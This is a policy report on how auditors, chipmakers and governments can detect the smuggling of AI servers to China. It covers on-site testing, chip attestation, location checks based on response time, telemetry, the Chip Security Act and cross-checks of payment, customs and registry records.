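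Testing takes servers away from paying work. A server that cost $500,000 and lasts five years loses about $11 of value an hour, so testing 26 of them for an hour costs under $300 in lost time. If a customer is training a model across 1,000 servers and the whole job stops when one drops out, an hour's halt wastes more than $11,000. The operator may ask the auditor to wait until the job can pause safely. This is a fair request, but it could also give a dishonest buyer time to prepare, so the contract should specify how long the auditor has to wait.

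Genuine servers also break down. If 2 per cent are out of order at any moment, a sample of 26 will include at least one broken machine 41 per cent of the time. An auditor who treated every dead server as fraud would soon accuse honest customers. When a machine fails to start, she should open the case and check the parts and their numbers, then ask for the repair record.

Servers in sealed cartons need a separate rule, since the dummies in New York were allegedly in boxes in a rented warehouse. The auditor can still pick serial numbers at random, have those cartons opened in front of her, and take the servers somewhere with enough power to run them. Testing five servers this way is inconvenient, but reasonable when the buyer has said that each box contains a working server worth half a million dollars.

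### Who receives the raw result

The raw result is everything the auditor collected before anyone summarised it: the serial numbers drawn, the output of each test, the unedited photographs and the time of each step. If it goes first to the sales manager who handles the account, that manager can soften or lose it. The auditor should send it from the site to two recipients at once, such as the seller's head of compliance and the audit committee of its board, so that each can notice if the other changes it.

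The US government does not always follow this practice itself. The inspector general's staff reviewed the files of 157 end-use checks and found that 111 lacked shipping records or other supporting evidence in the bureau's official system. When the auditors asked, specialists could supply further documents for 79 of the 111. For seven checks, they could find no documents, not even the inspector's trip report.

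Supervisors made the final decision on each check mainly from the trip report, and the specialists sometimes left out the photographs, emails or shipping papers. Without them, a supervisor depends on the inspector's account, much as Nvidia's executives depended on one manager's email about the room at Chief Telecom. These files all concerned Russia and Belarus, and the reviewers deliberately included every check that had gone badly, so the figures don't show how often evidence is missing from checks on AI servers.

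Sending out the raw result means the seller can no longer correct an auditor's mistake quietly. Once its board has seen evidence of missing servers, the company will also find it hard to claim that it did not know. Some sellers may therefore prefer a vaguer audit.

### Confidentiality and access abroad

Data centres have good reasons to keep strangers out. Their customers may compete with one another, and a photograph of one tenant's racks can reveal another's equipment. The server under test may also hold a customer's data or an unreleased model. An auditor can avoid most of these risks by asking only for the servers drawn for testing, disconnected from the customer's storage and started from her own drive. She doesn't need to read anything the customer has saved. The operator can watch her throughout and check her drive beforehand, provided it doesn't learn the day's inputs.

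Confidentiality has also become a weaker excuse since the November export rule. According to the National Law Review, the bureau now expects exporters to obtain and keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. The requirement covers only these records and does not give an auditor the right to enter the building.

That right has to come from a contract or from the host government. A seller can write it into the terms of sale, but in a colocation facility the landlord controls access and has no contract with the seller. The seller would therefore need the landlord's written consent before shipping the servers. If the landlord refuses, the seller is warned while it still has them.

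US officials also need local cooperation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives other governments a reason to provide it. The Commerce Department says in the rule that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements. It is too early to tell whether this will get inspectors into more buildings.

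Dishonest buyers will refuse inspections unless refusal has consequences. In Gujarat, about three plants in ten filed no audit report in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants under the old rules were among them. The US bureau rates a check "unverified" when its inspector cannot complete it, for instance because the company will not cooperate or cannot be found. It can then put the company on its public Unverified List. But none of the 29 unverified checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 led to a listing, and only 8 of 65 did in 2023. Listing is optional, though specialists told the inspector general that they should have nominated the parties in 19 of these cases.

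In one of those checks, a company did not respond to the inspector and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods had supposedly gone. The inspector recommended listing the company, but nobody followed up. A seller can be stricter and stop all further deliveries to a buyer who turns an auditor away.

### How many inspectors there are

The bureau carried out 2,988 end-use checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, or about 1,500 a year, across every kind of product it controls. It told the inspector general that it then had 11 export control officers and one analyst abroad, in ten locations, and two agents who travelled from the United States to cover other countries. According to Grunewald, one officer is responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, which include four of the five countries in the November rule.

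The number of officers may have risen since. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General says Congress has provided money specifically to hire more of them, and Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* reports a 23 per cent increase in the bureau's budget for fiscal 2026. If the number of checks also rose by 23 per cent, the bureau would carry out about 340 more a year.

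Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, provided that inspectors visit larger sites more often. That is 840 visits a year, more than half of all the checks the bureau makes now. This workload is the main argument for using private auditors, since the bureau would need only 6 to 14 people to supervise them.

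He puts the cost at $2.5 million a year per million chips, about 0.005 per cent of their purchase price. That is roughly $3,000 a visit, which looks low for a surprise inspection that includes an hour of testing, especially if the auditor has to fly in. But even at ten times the cost, the programme would take only 0.05 per cent of the chips' purchase price, so cost is a poor reason not to inspect them.

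The bureau could make such audits a condition of an export licence, or waive the licence requirement for buyers who accept an auditor. Both options matter more now that sales to the five countries in the November rule generally require a licence. The bureau is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

Inspectors also have to decide which sites to visit. The bureau's specialists look for suspicious shipments largely by hand. The inspector general found that one specialist searched shipments from a year earlier while another went back as far as five years, and that none had carried out a formal risk assessment. The bureau has agreed to write down a method, but it refused to estimate how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a fixed number would push its staff to rush. That is a fair concern about quotas, but without some estimate, nobody can say whether 11 officers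 are too few or how many more Congress should fund.

The bureau also points out that almost 20 per cent of its 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus had a result other than favourable. Inspectors could not complete most of these, and they found signs of a violation in only 38 checks, or about 6 per cent of the total. A favourable rating also does not prove that the goods were there if the people on site had time to prepare.

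Several proposals would direct inspectors to the most suspicious cases. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes requiring approved logistics companies to tell the bureau when a consignment is late, so it can make a quick spot check. This would catch servers that disappear on the way, but not those that arrive as declared and leave a week later. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests checking locations remotely by measuring signal delays, and sending a person or asking for video when something looks wrong.

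An audit can also start with the distributor. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025) reports that Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a CNAS study, asked chip companies to audit their distributors' sales data and practices regularly. In Keelung, such an audit might have caught the mismatch in Albatron's stock.

Targeted visits find more fraud per trip than random ones when the information behind them is good. But an insider who knows what triggers a visit can help the buyer avoid it, for example by keeping each order small. Some visits should therefore be random, so that no buyer can be sure of avoiding one.

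Random visits still depend on inspectors being able to tell replicas from real hardware. Inspectors would reach Grunewald's figure of 95 per cent detection over six months if they had a 39 per cent chance each month of visiting the right site and always noticed the diversion there. If replicas replaced the missing hardware and inspectors recognised them on only one visit in 20, the same 70 visits a month would have about an 11 per cent chance of detecting the diversion over six months.

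## Evidence from the hardware itself

A serial-number label, like those on the alleged dummy servers in the New York case, is easy to counterfeit because anyone who has read the number can print it on another label. Modern AI chips can also hold a secret number, called a private key, which the maker installs at the factory and which should never leave the chip. Even an inspector cannot read the key. She can only test whether the chip can use it, and a replica with no chip inside would fail that test.

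### How a chip proves its identity

Device attestation, the procedure for asking, has three steps.

1. The checker sends the chip a challenge, a long random number that nobody has used before.
2. The chip adds a report on its own state, such as the version of its built-in software, and signs the whole message with its private key.
3. The checker tests the signature with a matching public key. This key comes with a certificate, in which the chip's maker confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip with a particular identity.

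Only the holder of the private key can produce a signature, which anyone can then check. Each challenge must be fresh, or a buyer could record a valid answer, ship the server to China and replay the recording later. A challenge of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many for anyone to record the answers in advance.

In a May 2026 post, Nvidia explains how attestation works in Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring large numbers of chips. A small program on each server collects measurements signed by the chips. An Nvidia verification service compares them with the values expected from untampered chips and reports a pass or fail, once a day or on request. The post does not mention a random challenge, so an outside auditor who relies on the software should ask to supply one.

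A valid answer proves that the chip with this key was working and reachable at that moment. It does not show where the chip is or whose work it is doing. A genuine chip in Shenzhen can sign the challenge as well as one in Kuala Lumpur, and a replica in Kuala Lumpur could forward the challenge over the internet to the real chip and return its answer.

The signature also identifies a chip but not its buyer, so somebody has to keep a list of which chips went into which server and who bought it. The 130 servers in the Keelung order would need 1,040 entries. An insider who can edit the list can defeat attestation without any technical skill, by listing chips that are running in Taiwan under an order that has gone to China. The chip designer and the assembler should therefore each keep a copy from the day the server leaves the factory and compare the copies regularly. Some entries will change for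 legitimate reasons, because repair staff replace broken chips, but each replacement should leave a faulty chip that somebody can produce as proof.

### What a quick answer proves about distance

Timing the answer can supply some of the missing information about location. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers quickly cannot be far away. The challenge has to travel out and the answer has to travel back, which gives:

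**maximum distance = 300 km × response time in milliseconds ÷ 2**

Suppose a buyer says its servers are in Kuala Lumpur, and a checker sends the chip a challenge from a computer in Singapore, about 310 kilometres away. The answer arrives after 8 milliseconds, so the chip is within 1,200 kilometres of Singapore. The nearest point on Hainan, the large island in China's far south, is about 1,970 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is not on Hainan or the Chinese mainland.

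The limit is almost four times the true distance because of delays on the way. Signals in glass fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so even a straight cable would need 3.1 milliseconds for the return trip. The other 4.9 milliseconds come from cable detours, network equipment and the chip's signing time. Every millisecond of delay adds 150 kilometres to the limit.

| Response time | Maximum distance from Singapore | What the answer rules out |
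|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 600 km | Jakarta, Bangkok and China |
| 8 ms | 1,200 km | Bangkok and China |
| 13 ms | 1,950 km | China, but only just |
| 35 ms | 5,250 km | Little of use, since Beijing is about 4,500 km away |

A dishonest buyer can delay an answer but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a quick answer is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow answer may only mean that the network was busy, so the checker can send a hundred challenges and use the quickest answer. Timing also catches a replica in Singapore that forwards challenges to a chip in Beijing, because the round trip takes at least 30 milliseconds whatever equipment the buyer installs.

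The time the chip takes to sign can make the measurement too loose to be useful. If signing took 50 milliseconds, the answer from Kuala Lumpur would arrive after about 55, and the limit on the chip's distance would be over 8,000 kilometres. The checker could subtract the signing time, but this is safe only if nobody can make the chip sign faster than she assumes.

Someone therefore has to decide how much delay to allow, and an insider in that job could help a buyer by allowing too much. Customers with poor connections will ask for more time, so an employee who raised one customer's limit from 12 to 35 milliseconds could describe the change as technical support, even though answers from Beijing would then pass. The limit should depend on the declared site, and nobody who works on the account should be able to change it.

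The method is weakest near a border. Taipei is about 180 kilometres from the Chinese coast, so a checker there could rule out the whole mainland only if the answer arrived within about 1.2 milliseconds. An answer after 3 milliseconds would still rule out Beijing and Shenzhen, but not the nearest part of Fujian province. For the servers in the Keelung case, response time could have exposed a move to a distant Chinese data centre but might have missed one just across the strait.

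Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), citing Tech Times, reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best. That is too coarse to reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres, so a buyer could move servers across town to an undeclared tenant without changing the result. The article also reports that a well-resourced adversary might make a chip appear to be somewhere permitted. One way would be to extract the chip's private key, since whoever has it can answer location checks from anywhere.

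### What telemetry adds

Attestation and timing cover only the moment of the test. Telemetry, the stream of readings that a machine sends about itself, can help cover the time between tests. Fleet Intelligence collects each chip's power use, temperature, workload and faults. A server packed into a crate leaves a gap in the continuous record that a steadily running server would produce. If Company-1's servers had been sending these readings, Supermicro could have seen remotely that thousands of machines bought for use were not running.

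A gap in reporting does not prove diversion, because servers also go offline when they are in storage or under repair, and some honest customers, such as banks and defence contractors, never connect theirs to the internet. Any workable scheme therefore needs exceptions, and whoever grants them becomes a target for corruption. In Keelung, the first 66 servers had allegedly all left Taiwan within eight weeks of arriving. If a sales manager had obtained a routine-sounding 60-day grace period for getting new servers online, the software would not have raised an alarm until they were gone.

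A seller can reduce this risk by connecting each server to the network during installation, with a technician from outside the sales team present. Exceptions should expire after a few days unless somebody renews them. If a site must stay offline, auditors should visit and run the tests themselves.

An employee who reads the alerts can also help a smuggler by ignoring one. If 2 per cent of servers are out of order at any time, a network of 12,500 has about 250 silent machines every day, so one wrongly closed alert would not look odd. Grouping the alerts by customer makes them harder to dismiss. An order of 130 servers would normally have two or three silent machines, so 74 would stand out. A rule could send the alerts for any customer with more than a tenth of its servers silent straight to the audit committee, so that no single employee could stop the warning.

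The buyer might also falsify the power and temperature readings, which pass through software on a computer that the buyer controls. Nvidia says that the chip signs the measurements used in the integrity check, but it makes no such claim about these readings. They can help an auditor spot anomalies, and the auditor should then request a signed response from the chip.

Telemetry reveals little about who is using a server. It might show that 600 chips started and stopped working at the same times, which suggests that one customer was renting all of them. That could matter under the November rule if the customer is Chinese, but the customer's name would have to come from the data centre's records.

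### Nvidia's software in late 2026

Nvidia first offered its monitoring software as an option, describing it as a service for keeping data centres running efficiently. Tom's Hardware pointed out in *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* that it could also locate chips. TechInformed, summarising a Reuters report, says the tool would estimate which country a chip was in from the time it took to communicate with Nvidia's servers. The software became generally available in May 2026 and is free.

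On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it will require its Fleet Intelligence software for neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia's figure is smaller than the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed alone imported, by Epoch AI's count.

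What the software can prove depends on the generation of chip.

| Generation | Chips in this trade | Monitoring | Device attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | H100, H200 | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | B300 | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Nvidia's newest | Yes | Yes |

The B300 servers in the Keelung case could therefore have produced signed responses through Fleet Intelligence, but the H100 servers that Greg Lui allegedly bought could not. Older chips abroad may stay in use for years, and auditors have to rely on weaker readings and site visits to check them.

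The announcement leaves out much that an auditor would need to know. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a neocloud that refuses. It has also not said whether the bureau will see the data outside an audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties.

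Whether the requirement applies also depends on how the buyer describes itself. As announced, it covers neoclouds, but Flying Tiger told Supermicro that it would run the servers itself. A buyer could avoid the software by claiming to be a manufacturer with a research department. Nvidia could prevent this by applying the requirement to every large order from outside the United States, but this would annoy customers who have no other reason to install the software.

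The buyer also keeps considerable control over the evidence. Customers can download reports from Fleet Intelligence and could alter them before passing them on, so an auditor should get the data from Nvidia directly. She should also ask how Nvidia established the location, because the May post describes grouping machines by the site where the customer enrolled them and does not mention response times. The post also describes sending alerts to customers who have asked for them, which helps when a fan breaks but not when the customer is smuggling the servers.

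Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that smuggled chips came from "our customers' customers' customer". The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he called the supply chain too complicated to track. That is a fair description of paperwork that passes through four or five companies, but a chip keeps the same key however often it is resold. Nvidia could therefore notice that a chip had stopped responding from its declared site without tracing every sale.

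Huang also said that Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some inspections were blocked. Remote checks would have helped, since an auditor can send a challenge without entering the site. A buyer can refuse remote checks too, by removing the software, but the refusal shows up the same day. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that no company can stop smuggling alone.

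### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some of this. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. The revised version gives companies much more freedom than the original.

| | As introduced, May 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 |
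|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the Commerce Department | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| What exported chips need | A mechanism that verifies location | A mechanism that allows reliable verification of illegal diversion, as far as practicable |
| Do on-site audits count? | Not as a substitute for location verification | Yes, periodic audits or inventories qualify |

The first column comes from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) and the second from the committee text quoted by Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The Commerce Department decides which mechanism to require under the committee version. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that this version accepts existing business practices as security mechanisms and lets the Commerce Secretary waive some requirements to protect American competitiveness.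 The Secretary would also have a year to write rules for reporting unauthorised movements of chips and changes of end user.

Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced. This is a serious weakness, since a lenient department could count visits like the two at Company-1 as compliance. The power to grant waivers would also move the problem of exceptions from the sales office to Washington. Publishing each waiver, or at least reporting it to Congress, would make a bad one harder to hide.

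The bill was not law in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, the last approval it needed from congressional leaders. Both chambers still had to pass the package, as they have every year for half a century. People familiar with the matter said negotiators made few changes to the text. The final version would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. If it becomes law in December 2026 with the committee's deadline, the department will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

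The November export rule deals with licences and the customers of data centres, so Nvidia's tracking requirement is a company policy. Nvidia can change it or make exceptions without asking anyone.

### Objections to tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of an interview in MIT Technology Review. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. But Nvidia's decision later that month to require Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. The software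 has not been publicly tested against a determined smuggler.

Security specialists worry that tracking will make chips easier to attack, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that location features would introduce vulnerabilities and could compromise the systems that depend on the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that the method uses security features that advanced chips already have. This reply addresses the security of the chips better than the security of the tracking service. A database showing where 100,000 AI chips are and how hard they are working would interest a foreign intelligence agency even if nobody could break into the chips. The checker could limit the damage by storing only the result of each test instead of a continuous history of every machine.

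The same history could breach customers' privacy. Power readings can reveal when a company is training a large model, and neoclouds may not want their chip supplier to know how much of their capacity is idle. Nvidia says its agent collects only machine data and cannot change a customer's settings, and it has published the source code so that customers can check. A chip's identity and rough location are usually enough for export compliance. A regulator could ask for workload data only when these raise doubts, but this would make it harder to spot fraud early.

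Cost is a weaker objection to free software than to new hardware, but extra checks can still delay sales. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the American server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that the new US rules add another layer of checks for honest Malaysian customers who have already passed proper screening. He said he would gladly install Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund similarly argues that officials could approve more exports if they could verify where chips are. This benefit depends on officials offering faster approval in return for tracking. If they only add tracking to the existing paperwork, honest sellers will lose orders rather than gain the benefit the bill's supporters expect.

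Fortune (2025) reported that Chinese officials have questioned whether Nvidia's chips are safe, after Americans discussed putting back doors and remote kill switches in them. Nvidia strongly denies that its chips have either. The passage of the bill quoted in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* only bars reading the law as requiring a kill switch, though supporters say the bill forbids them. A company could still add one voluntarily, or a later law could require it, so foreign buyers have some reason not to be reassured by the passage.

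Nvidia would lose little at present if this drove away Chinese customers, since it has stopped selling H200s in China. Buyers in Brazil or Indonesia matter more, because they can lawfully buy its best chips under licence and may come to see Chinese chips as safer. Letting an independent laboratory test the software and publish the results would give these buyers a better reason to trust it than another denial from Nvidia would.

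## Matching company, customs and payment records

A buyer who removes monitoring software from 80 servers would still find it hard to move them abroad without a bank, a freight company and a customs office making records. Supply-chain visibility is the ability to follow goods through such records as they change hands. It is useful for export compliance because it allows comparison of records kept by people with different interests. For example, a landlord's billing office wants to charge for all the power used and a customs officer wants every crate declared, and neither earns a commission on the servers.

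### One order of 100 servers

In a hypothetical order, an assembler sells 100 servers for $50 million through a distributor to a Malaysian company, which declares that it will run them all in a rented room in Kuala Lumpur. The servers arrive on 1 March. Between 20 and 31 March, the company exports 80 of them in four shipments of 20, bound for China through a third country. It keeps the other 20 running. Each server draws 10 kilowatts.

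| Outside record | What it shows | False entry it contradicts | When | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank record of the payment | A Hong Kong trading company supplied the money | The buyer is purchasing for itself | February | A parent company or lender is paying |
| Lease from the landlord's head office | 300 kilowatts of contracted power | The room can run all 100 | February | The buyer is expanding in stages |
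| Malaysian export declaration | 20 servers leaving the country | The buyer will not re-export | 20 March | Faulty machines are going back for repair |
| Power bill | 144,000 kilowatt-hours used in April | All 100 are in use | Early May | Installation is late, or work is scarce |
| Import data abroad | A jump in servers arriving from Malaysia | The servers stayed in Malaysia | May or June | Another exporter had a good month |
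| Repair and firmware requests | Almost nothing from 80 serial numbers | All 100 are in normal use | June or later | The site is offline, or the machines are reliable |

The table omits the assembler's shipping list and the distributor's invoice to the buyer because they agree. Both list 100 servers, and both are accurate because the first sale did happen. A compliance officer who compares only these two records will find nothing wrong.

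Only a check of the payment or the lease could have stopped the sale, and only a check of the export declaration could have stopped the servers at the border. The power bill arrives more than a month after the servers have left, but the seller can still hold the buyer's next order, and investigators can use the bill later.

Customs offices don't normally send a seller the serial numbers of departing goods. In the Keelung case, sending Supermicro the serial numbers of the 16 servers that allegedly left Taiwan first could have alerted the company before the other 58 followed, if the exporter had described the goods honestly.

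Malaysia wants to collect some of these records itself. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November that a new law will make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). He said some parties had rented space in local data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them, as the buyer does in the example.

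Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* argues that chips vary in how much power they draw, and that the plan could fail without physical audits. The April electricity bill can't distinguish 20 servers running at full power from 100 running at a fifth of their rated power, because both use the same amount of electricity. The bill is more useful for disproving a claim that all 100 have been training a model day and night, since they should then have used 720,000 kilowatt-hours. Johari also said that operators will pay for power they reserve but don't use, which makes it more expensive to rent a large empty room to pass a check.

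Missing repair requests are also weak evidence. If 5 per cent of servers in normal use need a repair in a given quarter, 100 servers will produce about five requests and 20 will produce about one. But about 4 per cent of honest buyers with 100 servers would also make no more than one request that quarter.

### How many honest orders look suspicious

A young company with a foreign investor and a half-finished room can fail several comparisons without doing anything wrong. For example, suppose a seller handles 1,000 orders a year, and buyers intend to divert 10 of them. The seller compares payment, lease and power use. Each comparison produces a mismatch on 10 per cent of honest orders and 80 per cent of diverted ones, independently of the others.

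| Mismatches needed to open a review | Honest orders reviewed | Diverted orders reviewed | Reviews that concern a diverted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 268 | About 10 | 4% |
| Two | 28 | 9 | 24% |
| Three | 1 | 5 | 84% |

Reviewing every order with at least one mismatch would take 556 working days a year at two days per review. Reviewing only orders with at least two mismatches would take about 73 days and miss only one more diverted order. However, if buyers divert only one order in 1,000, only 3 per cent of these reviews would concern a diverted order.

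Assuming that the comparisons are independent makes the method look better than it is. If the same tenth of honest orders fails all three comparisons, perhaps because they all come from new companies, the seller will review 99 honest orders whichever rule it chooses. The seller could settle many of these cases quickly by starting each review with a request for one outside document, such as a loan agreement. It should also pick a few orders at random to review, as with audits.

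### The American list of warning signs

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (13 May 2025), the US government's main list for this trade, gives sellers 11 warning signs and seven checks to carry out. The signs include an unknown installation address, a customer that won't say where its parent company has its headquarters, a freight forwarder named as the final recipient of a large order, and a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power, cooling and space.

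Some of the signs would flag many honest buyers. One covers any customer that received no advanced chips before October 2022, and another covers customers that did but have received significantly more since. Few successful AI companies would avoid both, because they would need to have been buying for years without significantly increasing their purchases.

The guidance also tells sellers to get a written statement from the data centre that the end user is allowed to operate there and that the site can run the servers. It recommends visiting the site or having independent certified auditors confirm the statement. This advice is sound as long as the person who manages the buyer's account isn't the one who signs the statement.

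None of the 11 signs concerns who is paying. The list supplements the bureau's older general guidance, so the omission doesn't excuse a seller from asking, but an employee who uses only this list could approve an order without checking who is paying.

Later measures have made parts of the guidance stricter. The bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence wherever it is located. The bureau had received questions about whether it still enforced this requirement, which dates from 2023. Sellers therefore have to check the ownership a buyer reports against company registers. The November export rule is also stricter about data centres that won't identify their customers. The National Law Review does not list the 2025 guidance among the documents that the rule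 rescinds, so sellers have good reason to keep using it.

### Who is really paying

A source-of-funds check traces the money behind a purchase. The seller first compares the name on the paying account with the buyer's. If they differ, the seller asks who the payer is, who owns it and why it is paying. Even if they match, the seller needs to know where the buyer got the money. A company with $5 million of annual revenue that orders $50 million of servers should be able to show a loan or an investment.

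Checking only the account that paid would miss the patterns alleged in two of this year's cases. Two Malaysian shipping companies allegedly funded Greg Lui's company, but manufacturers that sold to Lui presumably received payment from an ordinary American reseller. In the Keelung case, the payer was the distributor, which had allegedly advanced the money. A distributor that lends to a buyer should therefore have to tell the assembler who will repay the loan, and provide the bank record when the repayment arrives.

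Matching payment records is harder than checking a serial number. Banks keep customer information confidential, and the seller can't demand statements from a company it has no contract with. The buyer may also send the money through several accounts before it reaches the seller. Honest buyers often use leasing companies and outside investors too, so an unfamiliar payer is a reason to ask about the payment, but not to refuse the sale. The seller can require its distributors by contract to answer such questions, and it can wait for the answer before shipping.

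### Taiwan's permit for strategic high-tech goods

The International Trade Administration, part of Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs, runs the permit system that stopped the last 56 servers in Keelung. Exporters need a permit for goods on the official control list. They also need one for other goods whose use or user might contribute to nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or missiles, according to NOWnews' *最新戰略性高科技出口管制名單 墨西哥一口氣增加逾70個實體*. If an exporter without a permit tries to ship goods to anyone on the government's entity list, which has more than 11,660 names, customs officers hold them. This applies to any type of goods, according to Law.asia's *A tougher regulatory framework is set to redefine how critical semiconductor technologies*.

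The officers' legal basis for requesting a permit in Keelung is unclear. AI servers were apparently not yet on the control list, since Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, was still planning to add them in October. The officers may have relied on the rule about suspicious users. Either way, the officials who received the application could have sent the attached documents to Supermicro and asked whether they were genuine.

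Taiwan has tightened its export rules in stages, but they still leave a gap for servers. In November 2025 the ministry proposed adding 18 items to its export controls in three categories (advanced 3D printing equipment, advanced semiconductor equipment and quantum computers), according to Taipei Times (2025). Global Trade Alert's *Chinese Taipei* lists the change as taking effect on 11 February 2026. In June the trade administration expanded its entity list, but TrendForce cited a report that the rules still did little to keep finished servers from reaching China.

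Kung wants to add AI servers and advanced chips to the control list, which he says would make shipping restricted AI hardware to China a crime under the Foreign Trade Act. It is not currently a crime under that act, and prosecutors have to use other laws, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China* (2026). Kung declined to give a starting date.

Chuang (2026) reports in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* that Taiwan intends to align its rules with the US foreign direct product rule. Under that rule, Washington claims control over some goods made abroad with American technology. The plan follows from a trade agreement Taiwan signed with the United States in February. Legislators held a hearing on amending the Foreign Trade Act on 2 November. The Taiwanese broadcaster PTS reported that existing China-specific restrictions cover 12 kinds of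 chipmaking equipment but not chips, and carry no matching criminal penalty.

The legislature's legal bureau wants controls to begin before export, according to the Taiwanese edition of The Epoch Times. In Keelung, such a control could have applied when the buyer signed its end-user statement. But a permit for every domestic sale would burden many companies that never export.

Taiwanese and American officials may also hold different accounts of the same servers. Taiwan's economy ministry says Taiwanese manufacturers mostly build to order and the American customer applies for any US licence, according to 聯合新聞網's *美國BIS對超級智慧晶片、伺服器遠端存取出口管制升級 經濟部說話了* (2026). The licence application and the Taiwanese export declaration therefore come from different companies, so they are worth comparing.

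### What a chip registry would add

A chip registry would bring many of these comparisons into one place. The assembler would enter each server's serial number, the chips inside it, the buyer and the declared site. At every later sale, the seller and the buyer would each report the transfer, and the registry would accept it only if the two reports matched.

In the invented order, a registry alone would not reveal the diversion. The Malaysian company would report no sale, its Chinese customer would report no purchase, and the registry would still list 100 servers in Kuala Lumpur. Requiring monthly confirmation would only repeat the false number. A registry catches diversion when someone outside the colluding group also reports to it.

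Customs officers could add entries to the registry by opening shipments of computers at random and scanning the serial numbers. If they opened one in five, and the buyer split its 80 servers across four shipments, the chance of their opening at least one of the four would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent. If the buyer sent all 80 together, the chance would fall to 20 per cent, though a $40 million shipment may attract attention for other reasons. The officers would have to choose from everything declared as computing equipment, because a smuggler could describe the servers as cheap ones. Auditors, repair staff and the landlord's security desk could add entries too, but an entry from a landlord's employee who is helping the buyer would be no more reliable than the buyer's own.

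Entries from the buyer still have some value. They commit the buyer to a dated statement that investigators can later prove false, and an honest purchaser of second-hand servers can use the entries to check that the seller owns the servers.

The November export rule takes a modest step in this direction by requiring monthly reports on sales to recipients with an American parent. Exporters must report the parties, their ultimate parents, any additional end users, the destination, the product, the quantity and the date. The National Law Review's list of required details does not include serial numbers. An official could therefore learn that 100 servers went to a company in March but not whether a server found in Shenzhen was one of them.

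Reporting of resale would fill part of the gap. The 2025 guidance suggests asking each customer whether it will use the goods, keep them in stock or resell them, and to whom. Distributors could go further and report every sale by serial number. The assembler could then check a simple balance:

**servers received = servers sold on + servers in stock**

If a distributor has received 100 servers and reported selling 20, an auditor should find 80 in its warehouse. A distributor that falsely reports all 100 as sold to the declared buyer would still pass this check, so the assembler would have to ask randomly chosen buyers which serial numbers they received.

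The chip designer and the assembler should also share data, because each sees only part of the supply chain. Nvidia knows which chips it sold to Supermicro and which of them may have stopped responding, while Supermicro knows which customer bought the server containing them. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) is a partial precedent. It set out extra checks for the companies that manufacture and package chips, and some of those companies can formally attest to the features of a chip that another company designed. A similar duty could require an assembler to tell the designer where each chip went.

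### Secrecy, borders, cost and resale

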